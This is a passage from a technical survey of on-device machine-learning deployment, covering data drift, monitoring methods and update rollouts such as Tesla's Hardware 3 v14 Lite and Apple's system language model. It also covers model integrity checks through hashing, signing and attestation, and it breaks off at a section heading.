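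Even developers who monitor their deployed models have little evidence about which methods work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, for edge devices as well as servers. Only nine of them evaluated the method or tool in live use, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

Interviews could reveal more about commercial products, whose bug records are usually private. The interview studies summarised in Naveed and colleagues' survey paper do not focus on embedded developers, but two cover relevant problems. Lewis and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners and found that teams sometimes did not know how much computing power the model would have in use, or how quickly it had to respond. In the other study, ten people who worked on safety-critical systems said that it was unclear which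 checks to run during operation, that the checks used up resources, and that safety standards gave too little technical guidance.

Industrial devices may also have faults that rarely appear in public projects. Pitchai Muthu notes that embedded hardware can stay in service for more than five years, so a company may have to support old and new boards at once. A developer who tests only on a new board could miss a fault in an older board's drivers.

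Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that industrial field studies of models on microcontrollers are very rare. They studied a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables in the seabed for offshore wind farms. They built a model that fits in 32 kB of memory and gives up to three minutes' warning of dangerous peaks in the force on the part that guides the cable.

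Much of Scaramuzza and Tamburri's account concerns the data. The records mixed up "depth" and "elevation", and the daily reports gave only rough working times. For one cable, the report listed a working period of nearly three hours, but the sensors showed that digging began many minutes after the reported start. They converted all vertical measurements to four defined quantities and worked out the digging times from the vehicle's position. If the software on the vehicle did not make the same conversions, the model could receive a height where it expected a depth and still give an answer.

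The model's advice would reduce unproductive time by an estimated 11%. The estimate comes from replaying the advice against recordings of past work, so it does not show how operators would respond to the warnings at sea.

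## Observations of models in service: drift and what can be seen of it

A build that passes its tests at release can become less accurate later, even if nobody changes the model file. *Drift* is a change in the inputs, the sensors or the correct answers after deployment that makes earlier test results no longer apply. The surroundings may change, a sensor may age, a system update may alter how the device processes images or sound, or the same input may come to need a different answer. Drift seldom appears in bug records because there may be no faulty code to report.

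### New surroundings

Some of the longest records come from camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph passing animals. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected pictures from 546 camera traps, with at least six months of coverage from each. They tested models on the pictures in chronological order, mostly in 30-day intervals. The models did not run inside the cameras, so the results show the effect of changing scenes but not of the device's chip or software.

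The shift in a camera's mix of animals is the sum of the absolute changes in each species' share from one interval to the next. If a camera sees 80% deer and 20% foxes one month and half of each the next, the shift is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Two example cameras had shifts of 0.12 and 0.77, averaged over all intervals.

For eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, they stopped updating the model at different points and tested it on what came later:

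| When the updates stopped | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any training on the camera's own pictures | 76.2% |
| After the first quarter of the intervals | 73.1% |
| After half | 77.8% |
| After three quarters | 82.7% |

A model trained on data from the first quarter did 3.1 points worse than one that had not been trained on any data from the site. It may have fitted the early months' animals and vegetation too closely. The difference is only a rough estimate, because there were eight cameras and each row covers a different set of later months.

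Across 20 cameras, a model updated at every interval averaged 82.2% on the next interval. A model trained on pictures from all the intervals, including later ones, averaged 90.4%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the 8.2-point gap mainly to changes between intervals, although the second model also had more training data.

### Ageing or shifting sensors

Evidence on sensors is much weaker. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026) describes a ring that senses blood flow electrically. In a five-day test with five people, models fitted to each wearer became less accurate on later days unless they were recalibrated. The researchers attribute this loss to changes in the body's signals and in the electrodes' contact with the skin. Simple networks lost far more accuracy than networks designed to follow a signal over time.

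*Stress Monitoring in Healthcare* (2025) reports that a stress detector using wearable sensors on 15 nurses lost 8% of its performance a month. The cause could have been changes in the sensors, the nurses' bodies or their work. Researchers could separate the sensors' effect from the other two by having the same person wear an old and a new sensor at once.

Neither study shows what happens as a sensor wears out over years. Public evidence is even scarcer for vehicles and, as Scaramuzza and Tamburri noted, for industrial machines.

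### System updates

The clearest measurement of how a system update affects an AI model comes from breast cancer screening in Scotland. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial AI program on 55,916 screenings from three years. The images came from five X-ray machines of the same model, four of which received a software update on different dates during that time, while the AI stayed the same. The AI ran on a computer separate from the X-ray machines, but a software update to a phone's camera could affect an AI model in the same way.

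The table shows the share of women recommended for further examination, as a range over the months:

| | Old machine software | New machine software |
|---|---|---|
| AI program | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The AI's rate jumped on each machine when that machine was updated, which makes another cause unlikely. The human readers' rate barely changed, so staff looking at the pictures would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The study used past screenings, so the AI's recommendations did not affect anyone's care. To keep the rate steady, the developer had to raise the score at which the AI recommended further examination from 0.27 to 0.43.

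Google had a similar problem with its mammography system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, in a live trial with 9,266 cases at 12 sites, the inputs had shifted and the threshold needed resetting. The trial did not influence patients' treatment either.

Updates also complicate research with consumer wearables. *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* warns that a change of software version can look like a change in how active people are. Major updates come out every year, and most users in its sample installed all of them. According to *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients*, manufacturers often change their algorithms without telling users. An outside researcher may therefore be unable to tell whether the model changed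 or only the software around it.

### Changes in the right answer

Suppose a camera on a packing line accepts apples with blemishes up to 5 mm, and the buyer lowers the limit to 3 mm. The apples, the pictures and the model's outputs stay the same, but some of the outputs are now wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this *concept drift*, a change in the link between inputs and right answers.

Field measurements are hard to find for drift in which the correct label for an input changes but the inputs themselves do not. The nearest example is *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026), which followed 21 types of internet-connected device for more than two years and used classifiers to identify each type from its network traffic. The devices' behaviour changed over time, so the patterns the classifiers had learned no longer reliably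 matched the right device. Training on newly labelled traffic kept the classifiers accurate. The inputs also changed, so the study does not isolate this kind of drift.

### Why drift is harder to see on a device

In a data centre, every input arrives in one place, where engineers can store it and look for changes. On a device, they face several obstacles:

- **No labels.** Users rarely tell an app what the right answer was. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on very small devices, finds that missing labels are often what keeps a method from working in practice.
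- **Privacy.** As *TinyMLOps* (2022) points out, regularly sending inputs to the cloud would undo one of the main reasons for running the model on the device.
- **Connection.** A device may have to save its statistics until it has Wi-Fi or the user's permission. Devices that are seldom online, or whose owners refuse, will be missing from the results.
- **Memory.** A small greyscale picture of 96 by 96 pixels takes up about 9 kB, so 32 kB of memory would hold only three. Twenty counters of 4 bytes each take up 80 bytes, but nobody can look at them later to see what was in the pictures.

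*TinyMLOps* adds that different hardware may need different versions of a model. If accuracy falls on one type of phone, engineers have to work out whether the inputs, the phone or that version of the model is responsible.

Sometimes a device can produce its own labels. *What changes after deployment?* mentions drones whose flight controller supplies the correct labels for another onboard model. It also mentions devices that prompt the user to follow a fixed sequence of actions, so that the software knows what each signal should mean. Neither method would help an app that identifies birds from photographs.

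### Monitoring confidence

The simplest monitor checks how confident the model is. A classifier gives each label a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The monitor flags any input whose highest probability is below a threshold, such as 90%. This takes almost no extra computation and doesn't require knowing the correct label for each input.

It can miss confident errors, however. Suppose a car's camera distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and electric scooters then become common. A scooter rider, standing upright, gets scores of 6 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for car. The probability of "pedestrian" is:

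e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) ≈ 98%

A monitor that flags low-confidence predictions raises no flag when the model labels a scooter "pedestrian" with 98% confidence, although the scooter may be moving several times as fast as a person on foot. The 98% means only that "pedestrian" fits much better than the model's other two labels. The same monitor would flag a real pedestrian whom the model recognised correctly in fog with 80% confidence.

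Confident errors also occur in practice. The stress detector for nurses gave 6.2 false alerts per 12-hour shift with its confidence threshold at 95%. In the camera-trap study, average confidence was only moderately related to accuracy, and many cameras did not fit the pattern. Jeon and colleagues also tried using confidence to decide when a model needed an update, but this method did about as well as guessing.

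### Comparing distributions

A monitor can also compare a batch of recent inputs or outputs with a batch from before release. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number at a time, such as brightness or confidence. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each batch below that value, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 10% of the old confidence scores were below 0.9 and 35% of the new ones are, the largest difference is at least 0.25.

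With a large old batch, a difference of 0.25 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level after about 30 new inputs, but a difference of 0.05 needs about 740 inputs. A phone app used twice a day would take about a year to collect that many. The test also reacts to harmless changes, such as more pictures taken at night, and it would not detect the buyer's new rule about apples.

More elaborate detectors are meant to estimate whether a change matters. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) describes two that estimate, without new labels, whether a model would benefit from retraining. The researchers tested them with models that locate devices by radio signals and models that find faulty wireless links. The detectors' F1 scores were 0.88 to 0.94 on the first task and 0.80 to 1.00 on the second.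 F1 combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

The study of internet-connected devices used its detector to decide how much new traffic to label. Over two years, this worked at least as well as several confidence-based methods and needed fewer labels. The detector also showed which traffic features had changed, which a confidence score cannot do.

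### Uploaded samples and counts

If some users agree to share a small sample of inputs, people can label them and measure accuracy directly. Suppose each phone takes two pictures a day and uploads 1% of them, or one picture every 50 days. If accuracy is about 90%, measuring it to within 2 points takes roughly 860 labelled pictures:

| Group | Uploads per day | Time to collect 860 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 phones | 2,000 | Less than half a day |
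| One phone model, 1% of the total | 20 | 43 days |
| One phone | 0.02 | More than a century |

Sampling can therefore reveal a problem that affects all users, but it will not find one phone with a scratched lens.

Reporting counts of the model's answers reveals less about the user than uploading its inputs. In the mammography study, a monthly count of the AI's recommendations would have been enough to detect the problem. With 300 screenings a month and a normal recommendation rate of 10%, the count would usually vary by chance between 20 and 40. At a rate of 30%, it would be about 90.

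A count alone cannot show why the rate rose, since a real increase in cancer could also raise it. De Vries and colleagues could rule that out because the human readers' rate had stayed steady. They found the cause by checking the data stored with each image, which included the machine's software version. If a phone app reported only its answers, without the system version, its developer would have to guess the cause.

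### A test with simulated phones

In *Nazar*, Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023) describe a monitoring system for models on phones that combines these methods. They considered eight ways of detecting drift and ruled out most as impractical for phones, for example because they needed a second model or examples of drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did slightly better than a confidence threshold on batches of more than four pictures, but the researchers chose the threshold because it works on one picture at a time.

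They tested the threshold on animal pictures, half of them altered with 16 effects such as blur and snow. Its best F1 score was 0.73. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flagged every picture in this test would score 0.67. If *d* is the share of altered pictures that the detector flags and *f* is the share of unaltered pictures that it flags by mistake, then with equal numbers of each:

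F1 = 2*d* / (1 + *d* + *f*)

Several combinations give a score of 0.73:

| Altered pictures flagged | Unaltered pictures flagged by mistake |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 57% |

Drift may also be much rarer in use than in this test. If the detector works as in the third row and drift affects 5% of 1,000 pictures, it would flag 40 of the 50 affected pictures and about 370 of the other 950, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

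Nazar therefore looks for patterns across many phones. After each picture, the phone sends the flag to the cloud with details such as the time, place and model version, and the system adds the weather. Hao and colleagues illustrate the analysis with five entries from New York and Helsinki:

1. Both pictures taken in snow have flags, compared with one of the three taken on clear days. A flag is therefore three times as likely in snow.
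2. New York also looks suspicious, because two of its three pictures have flags, compared with one of Helsinki's two.
3. Nazar treats the flags in snow as explained and checks again. New York now has one flag in three pictures, which is below the system's cut-off.
4. Nazar reports snow as the cause.

Nazar's analysis identified the causes perfectly in seven of eight tests, which used different combinations of rain, snow and fog, including one with none. But Nazar can only find causes that are recorded in the log. Hao and colleagues give the example of a faulty lens from one supplier, a problem the system might wrongly attribute to the phone model or the location.

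The log also reduces users' privacy. By default, phones upload 1% of their pictures, and the log holds each phone's identifier, location and local time for every use of the model. Someone with access to the log could follow a user's movements without seeing any pictures. Hao and colleagues list better privacy protection as future work.

The phones in this study were simulated, and software added rain, snow and fog to existing pictures according to real weather records. A trial on real phones would have to measure false alarms over months of ordinary use, with people labelling a sample of the pictures to check the flags. Few results of that kind have been published.

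Phone makers and app companies are in the best position to run such trials, but they publish little about drift, perhaps partly because they have no labels either and so don't know how accurate their models are in use. They also have commercial reasons not to publicise failures, and any figure they published might be out of date after the next update.

### What is inside published apps

Outsiders can at least examine the model files. Li, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, searched more than 7 million Android apps and found 56,682 that used AI, about three quarters of which ran neural networks on the phone. About 80% of the AI apps had been updated five times or fewer. The true update counts may be higher, because the researchers counted versions in an archive that may be incomplete.

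Among 4,818 apps that had received updates, the model file had changed at some point in 2,225 (46%). The other 54% had kept the same model through their updates.

These figures give an abandoned app the same weight as one with millions of users. *Smart at what cost?* (2021) covered only the most popular free apps, up to 500 in each category of Google's store. They made up about 0.6% of the store's apps, but most downloads go to a small number of popular apps.

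Agyemang and colleagues examined 1,137 files of Apple's own models from several Apple systems, some of them copies of the same model. The files used all nine versions of Apple's model format, and 351 used the oldest. An old format does not prove that a model is old, but four text-message filters on an iPhone X running iOS 16.7 were byte-for-byte identical to files in iOS 26.1, which shows that some files have lasted across releases.

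The filters also differ by region. Those for Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese take message text directly, while the US English filter is a different kind of network that needs the text converted into numbers first. Testing one region's filter may therefore reveal little about another's, even on the same model of phone.

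## Cases of updating models on devices already in use

When a developer replaces a model on a cloud server, every user gets the new one at once. To replace a model on devices, the developer has to compress and convert the new one for each kind of chip. The update then depends on whether each device is online and has room for it, and whether the owner accepts it.

### The path of an update

Each new reference model requires a new set of builds. According to *TinyMLOps*, even a single device may need several, such as a smaller one for when the battery is low or the connection is slow. The paper recommends that retraining automatically start the compression of every build and that developers record how they optimised each one. The code that prepares the input and interprets the output may also have to change.

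Compressing the model again can cancel a small correction, just as it can partly undo unlearning. A developer who fixes a mistake in the reference model therefore has to check that the fix still works in each build.

The developer then signs the file. A program combines the file's contents with a secret key to produce a signature, which the device checks with a matching public key. A valid signature means that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The check does not test how the model behaves, so a faulty model with a valid signature will still install.

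Developers can limit the damage from such a fault by releasing an update in stages. If a fault affects one device in 10,000, a first stage of 10,000 devices has a 63% chance of including at least one affected device. With 30,000 devices, the chance is 95%. A staged release only helps if somebody notices and reports the fault, and if the first group resembles the rest. In an April 2026 call with investors, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk said that the company would release unsupervised driving area by area, because one city may have an unusually complex junction that others lack (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

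During an update, a phone that keeps its old 1 GB model until the new one has started needs 2 GB of storage. A microcontroller with 1 MB of storage and a 600 kB model has no room for two copies, so it has to overwrite the old one. If the power fails halfway, it may have no working model. Pitchai Muthu therefore wants industrial teams to test recovery and rollback before they ship a device.

Small wireless devices also have little energy and bandwidth to spare. If a soil sensor sends 100 bytes of readings a day, a 300 kB model is as much data as it sends in about eight years. Sending only the changed part of the model would help, but the developer then has to know exactly which version each sensor has.

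Rolling back a faulty update means restoring the previous model. If the update also changed the input code or the system software, the old model may not work properly until the developer restores those too. A device that installed the update and then went offline will keep using it until it reconnects.

### Why a better model makes new mistakes

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model on the same 10,000 items. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 2% of the items that the old model got right are now wrong:

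| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| **Old model wrong** | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The new model fixes 380 of the old model's mistakes and makes 180 new ones. These 180 are *regressions*, items that an earlier version got right and a later one gets wrong, and they make up 22.5% of the new model's mistakes. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any number of regressions from 0 to 800, so the developer has to compare the models item by item to count the regressions.

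Regressions happen because training adjusts all of a model's decisions together. If a developer teaches a car's camera to recognise scooter riders, the model has to learn a new boundary between scooter riders and pedestrians, and it may misclassify some pedestrians it previously recognised. Even when no category is added, different training data or a different random starting point can change decisions that were close.

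A regression can do more harm than an old mistake because people learn where a model fails. A driver who knows that the car handles a certain bend badly will take over there. After an update, the car may handle that bend well but fail at another one, where the driver has learned to trust it.

A change in how a model is compressed can alone cause regressions. In Singh's comparison of two 4-bit builds of the same model, about 9% of the answers went from right to wrong. A newly trained model could differ much more from its predecessor.

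Public descriptions of model updates tend to list improvements. Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, for example, states that a new language model follows instructions more accurately, but does not report how often it performs worse than the previous model.

### Tesla's Hardware 3 cars

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer, brake and navigate, but the driver has to watch the road. Its models run on a computer in the car. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026), Tesla fitted cars with a computer and cameras, together called Hardware 3, from early 2019 to early 2023. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) puts their number at about four million. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists 9.7 million vehicles delivered by the end of June, so roughly two in five have Hardware 3.

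The newer Hardware 4 can run larger models, mainly because it can read its memory faster. Musk said in April that Hardware 3 had only an eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. If a driving model has to read all its weights for every decision, Hardware 3 can decide as often as Hardware 4 only if its model is about an eighth of the size. A larger model would make decisions less often, which is hardly acceptable in a moving car.

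In October 2025, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company planned a smaller version of its new software, version 14, for its older HW3 cars. He expected this "v14 Lite" in the second quarter of 2026, as Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms FSD 14 ‘Lite’ for Older HW3 Cars Coming in 2026* (2025) reports. Meanwhile, those cars stayed on version 12.

In the April 2026 call, Musk acknowledged that cars with Hardware 3 would never drive without supervision, although Tesla had once thought they could. He offered customers who had bought the software either a discount on a newer car or replacement of the computer and cameras. He said service centres would be too slow for so many replacements, so Tesla would need small factories in major cities. Elluswamy added that v14 Lite would arrive at the end of June with basically all the features of the full version.

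Tesla made v14 Lite by distilling the larger model into one that suits the older cameras and computer. According to IT之家's *特斯拉重启HW3车型FSD v14 Lite推送，新增多项功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, version 14 was itself distilled from the software for Tesla's Cybercab taxi. The older cars therefore run a model that has been distilled twice, and each round can introduce new differences. Tesla's quarterly update lists what v14 Lite can do, such as parking at the destination and handling merging traffic, but does not compare its error rate with the full version's.

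The release took place in stages:

1. At the end of June, Tesla sent the first build to a small number of early testers in the United States, then paused the release.
2. On 21 July, it resumed with a new build. Drivers could now start the system from park without pressing the brake, and choose where to park before arriving.
3. Tesla then opened the release to ordinary owners, but only for the Model 3 and Model Y. It also began deliveries in South Korea in July.
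4. In September, owners of the larger Model S and Model X were still waiting, as IT之家's *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026) reported.
5. In mid-October, some of those cars received v14 Lite too. According to Schock (2026), in *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X*, their version could not yet reverse, start from park or offer a choice of parking places.

The name "v14 Lite" therefore covered several builds with different abilities. A Model S owner could not use a good result from a Model 3 in July to predict how their own car would perform in October.

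The new model may also have strained the old hardware. 快科技's *特斯拉v14 Lite被指烤坏HW3老电脑！大量车主报过热罢工 有人直接烧坏* (2026), which relays a report by the American site Electrek, describes owners whose computers overheated after the update. A warning appears above 90°C, and one owner measured 96°C. The car then switched off the driving system until the computer had cooled. Some owners said their computers had failed completely and needed replacing.

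These reports do not establish that v14 Lite caused the warnings. The same warning had appeared for years before the update, often because of low coolant or a blocked radiator, and Tesla has not confirmed a link. The wide release also came in July, when many of the cars would have been hot anyway. But a larger model could plausibly heat the computer more. Because the update was released in stages, Tesla could settle the question by comparing cars that had it with similar cars still waiting for it in the same weeks and climate.

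The promised hardware replacement became less likely during the year. In October, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) reports that Musk gave a new explanation at the shareholder meeting in December. He said a controller fault had reduced Hardware 3's bandwidth to an eighth of Hardware 4's, instead of the intended third. Musk again mentioned a discount, or a transfer of the software to a new car, and Schock considers the replacement plan practically dead. By the same rough calculation as before, the intended bandwidth would have allowed a model more than two and a half times as large as the reduced bandwidth does.

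### Apple's system language model

Apps on Apple devices can use a language model that comes with the operating system. An app's developer does not control when this model changes. Apple replaced it in version 26.4 of its operating systems and again in version 27, and users get the new model when they update their devices.

Apple announced the first of these changes to developers in February 2026 and released version 26.4 on 24 March (applech2, 2026), so developers had about three to seven weeks to test their apps. The new model was better at following instructions and using software tools. Apple had also adjusted its safety filters to block fewer harmless requests, so an app that relied on the old filters to stop certain text had to be retested even if its answers had improved.

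Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells developers to save the old model's replies, run the same prompts on the new model and compare the two. It advises saving the replies early, because the older model is available for comparison only during the beta programme. If the replies have changed in an unwanted way, the developer can write a new prompt and have the app choose the prompt based on the system version.

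Apple's sample code uses one prompt for versions 26.0 to 26.3 and another for version 26.4 or later. Version 27 changes the model again, but this code would still use the 26.4 prompt. Nothing would crash, and users would be the first to try the new combination unless the developer had tested it.

Developers can also keep their prompts on a server, try a new one on a small group of users and quickly withdraw it if it works badly. The model itself stays the same because it is part of the operating system.

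### Adapters that lost their base model

Until version 27, developers could also train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that specialises the system model for one app. The system model's own weights stay fixed during this training, so the adapter learns corrections specific to them. Suppose the system model produces 0.70 at one step and the adapter adds 0.05 to reach the desired 0.75. If a new system model produces 0.76 at that step, the same adapter raises it to 0.81.

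Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* requires a separate adapter for each version of its training toolkit, which contains the matching model. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 training examples for a simple task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. The developer also has to evaluate every adapter again, including for safety, and keep the different versions on a server so that each device can download the right one.

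The last toolkit covers version 26 of Apple's systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, a developer whose apps used adapters asked when the version 27 toolkit would appear and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters. An Apple engineer confirmed this to alex_und3r in *Adapter Problem* and said that Apple had announced it at its 2026 developer conference.

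The engineer suggested using the system model without an adapter or supplying a complete model with the app. Without the adapter, the app may lose the specialised behaviour that its developer tested. Supplying a complete model lets the developer decide when it changes, but a model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up about 1.5 GB, more than nine times as much as an adapter. An app that supports both generations of the operating system may need an adapter on version 26 and one of these replacements on version 27.

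A mismatch between an adapter and its model can be detected. Alex_und3r was trying to solve a different problem, in which an app downloaded its adapter but then stopped with an error that no compatible adapter was available. Stopping is inconvenient, but safer than silently combining an adapter with the wrong model.

### Hardware lifetimes and the spread of versions

Car computers stay in use much longer than a typical model version. At the end of 2026, Tesla's Hardware 3 cars are nearly four to nearly eight years old. The oldest are well past the five years that Pitchai Muthu mentions for industrial devices.

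Even a high rate of installation leaves many old versions behind. Suppose a developer releases four updates a year to a million devices, and each device has an 80% chance of installing the latest version before the next one appears. After several releases, the devices are spread out like this:

| Version | Share | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 80% | 800,000 |
| One behind | 16% | 160,000 |
| Two behind | 3.2% | 32,000 |
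| Three or more behind | 0.8% | 8,000 |

Owners who refuse one update probably refuse others too, so more devices would be far behind. Actual update rates vary widely. Most Apple Watch users in the activity study installed every major update. Tesla took about three and a half months to get v14 Lite from its first testers to the Model S and Model X, a delay caused by the company rather than by owners.

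Personalised models would create even more versions. *TinyMLOps* describes *federated learning*, in which each device trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server. The server averages the changes and sends an improved model back to all the devices. If the devices instead keep their own changes, each one ends up with a different model, and no test in the data centre would have covered exactly that model. For example, a machine monitor might have learned the normal vibrations of one pump.

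### Frequent updates or a frozen model

Frequent updates let developers correct known mistakes, close security holes and adapt the model to changed surroundings. The main argument against them is that every update can introduce regressions, and earlier test results no longer apply to the new build. Test results for a frozen model stay relevant for longer, and its users can learn where it fails.

How often to update depends partly on how fast the model loses accuracy. Suppose it loses 0.2 percentage points a month, and each update restores the loss but turns 1.8% of all items from right to wrong, as in the earlier example. Average accuracy would be about one point lower with yearly updates than with monthly ones, but users would face one round of new mistakes a year instead of twelve. Monthly updates would probably cause fewer regressions each time, since successive models would be more alike.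 The extra point may be worth the more frequent changes in a photo search app, but I expect the twelve rounds of new mistakes would be the bigger problem in a medical alarm.

 

Gentzen, Bensalem and Jukan (2024), in *Effective ML Model Versioning in Edge Networks*, simulated this choice for five models on four small servers. They compared a program that learned when an update was worthwhile with always updating, never updating and updating at random. Under moderate load, the learned policy gave faster responses than constant updating and still improved accuracy, security and reliability. Under heavy load it helped less, because each update delayed the requests already waiting. However, the simulation assumed that a new version was always more accurate, so it left out regressions, which are the best reason to freeze a model.

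A frozen model can also give different results when the hardware or software around it changes. In the Scottish breast-screening study, an update to the X-ray machines changed the results of an unchanged AI program. A manufacturer that freezes a tested model therefore also has to control updates to the sensor, the runtime and the operating system, or repeat the test whenever one of them changes. Phone app developers usually can't prevent system updates, so they have to repeat the test after each one.

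Sometimes a small adjustment is enough, such as the higher threshold that the Scottish program needed. A new threshold takes only a few bytes to send, leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to reverse. With a higher threshold, the model may miss some cancers it would have caught before, but the developer can list every affected case in advance by looking for scores between the old and new thresholds.

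## Checking on the device which model is running and whether it matches

After an update, a developer needs to know which model each device is running and whether that model behaves like the one that passed the tests. These questions need different checks because a model can produce nonsense even when the device has the right file, as happened when Cai and colleagues ran two language models on a phone's NPU.

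### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore check whether a 1 GB model on a device matches the tested one by comparing their 32-byte hashes.

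Someone who swaps the model file could also swap the published hash, so the developer signs the hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this. The signing program hashes every file in the model, including its settings and its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and signs the list of hashes. If the developer signed only the weights, someone could replace the tokenizer and the model would misread its input.

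*Secure boot* checks the software that starts before any app:

1. When the device powers on, the chip runs a small program that its manufacturer built in.
2. This program checks the signature of the bootloader, which loads the operating system, and starts it only if the signature is valid.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system can then check apps and model files, if the manufacturer extended the chain that far.

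*Remote attestation* lets somebody elsewhere find out what is on the device. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, describe the usual exchange:

1. The person checking sends the device a new random number.
2. A protected part of the chip hashes the software.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that other software cannot read.
4. The person checking verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

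The random number prevents the device from replaying an old answer. The exchange checks the model only if the protected part also hashes the model file, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not all deployments do this. The person checking also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Attestation shows which software a device holds but not what it computes afterwards. Kiri and colleagues built a *proof of execution* for microcontrollers to cover that computation. One protected program reads the sensor and runs the model, and the chip signs a statement that links the program, the model and the answer. The person checking the statement never has to see the sensor's picture. On a development board, the proof added 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, to the running time, which implies that one run of the model took about 1.2 seconds. The chip ignores all other events during the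 run so that nothing can interfere, which could be a problem for a device that has to react in less than 1.2 seconds.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is the expected one | Who made it, and whether the device uses it |
| Signature | The holder of the key approved the file | Whether the model works |
| Secure boot | The device started approved software | What happens after the start |
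| Attestation | The device held the expected software when it checked | What it computes later |
| Proof of execution | This program and model produced this answer | Whether the program is correct and the sensor works |

Language models are too large for the protected memory of most devices. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system that checks a few layers at a time for a hidden watermark while the model runs, and resets the device if a check fails. If someone has altered one of 32 layers and each round checks two layers at random, the chance of missing the altered layer is 94% after one round and 1% after 72. A user could receive many replies from the altered model before the system detects the change.

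A hash covers a file, so it cannot reveal a scratched lens or a fault in the chip's arithmetic. A developer can also hash the runtime, but if the runtime is faulty, matching hashes only show that every device has the same fault.

### How compression breaks the chain

Compressing a model produces a new file with a different hash, so a developer's signature on the reference model does not cover the deployed build. Whoever compresses the model can sign the result, but that signature shows only who made the file, not which model they started from. To confirm the original model, an outsider has to repeat the compression and get the same file.

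*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models in the GGUF format. None came with a complete enough record of how its files were made for an outsider to repeat the process exactly. By comparison, independent rebuilds can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

One missing detail was a compiler setting that controls how often the computer rounds. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. If it rounds the product first, 1.21 becomes 1.2 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.01. In compression software, such differences can change the step size for a block of weights and therefore the stored integers. With the setting off, the two types of processor that Liu and Tsai compared produced identical files, and perplexity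 hardly changed (10.750 instead of 10.744).

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections. The published descriptions were enough to rebuild only one. Once they supplied the compiler setting and the exact number format of each part of the model, they could reproduce seven of the eight on an ordinary PC processor.

Recalculating the calibration statistics from the same text gave slightly different numbers, and using them changed 141 of one model's 335 tensors, the arrays in which the file stores its weights. Liu and Tsai therefore want whoever compresses a model to publish the exact statistics used and sign a list of everything that went into the file. A company that compresses its own model can keep this record internally, but outsiders then have to trust the company.

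A compressed model can exactly match a rebuild from its original weights and still not work. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks. Seven solved at most 6 of 164 tasks, although less compressed versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every weight matched, so the compression recipe itself had ruined these models. At three levels of compression, adding calibration data raised one model's score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

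### Reference inputs and tolerances

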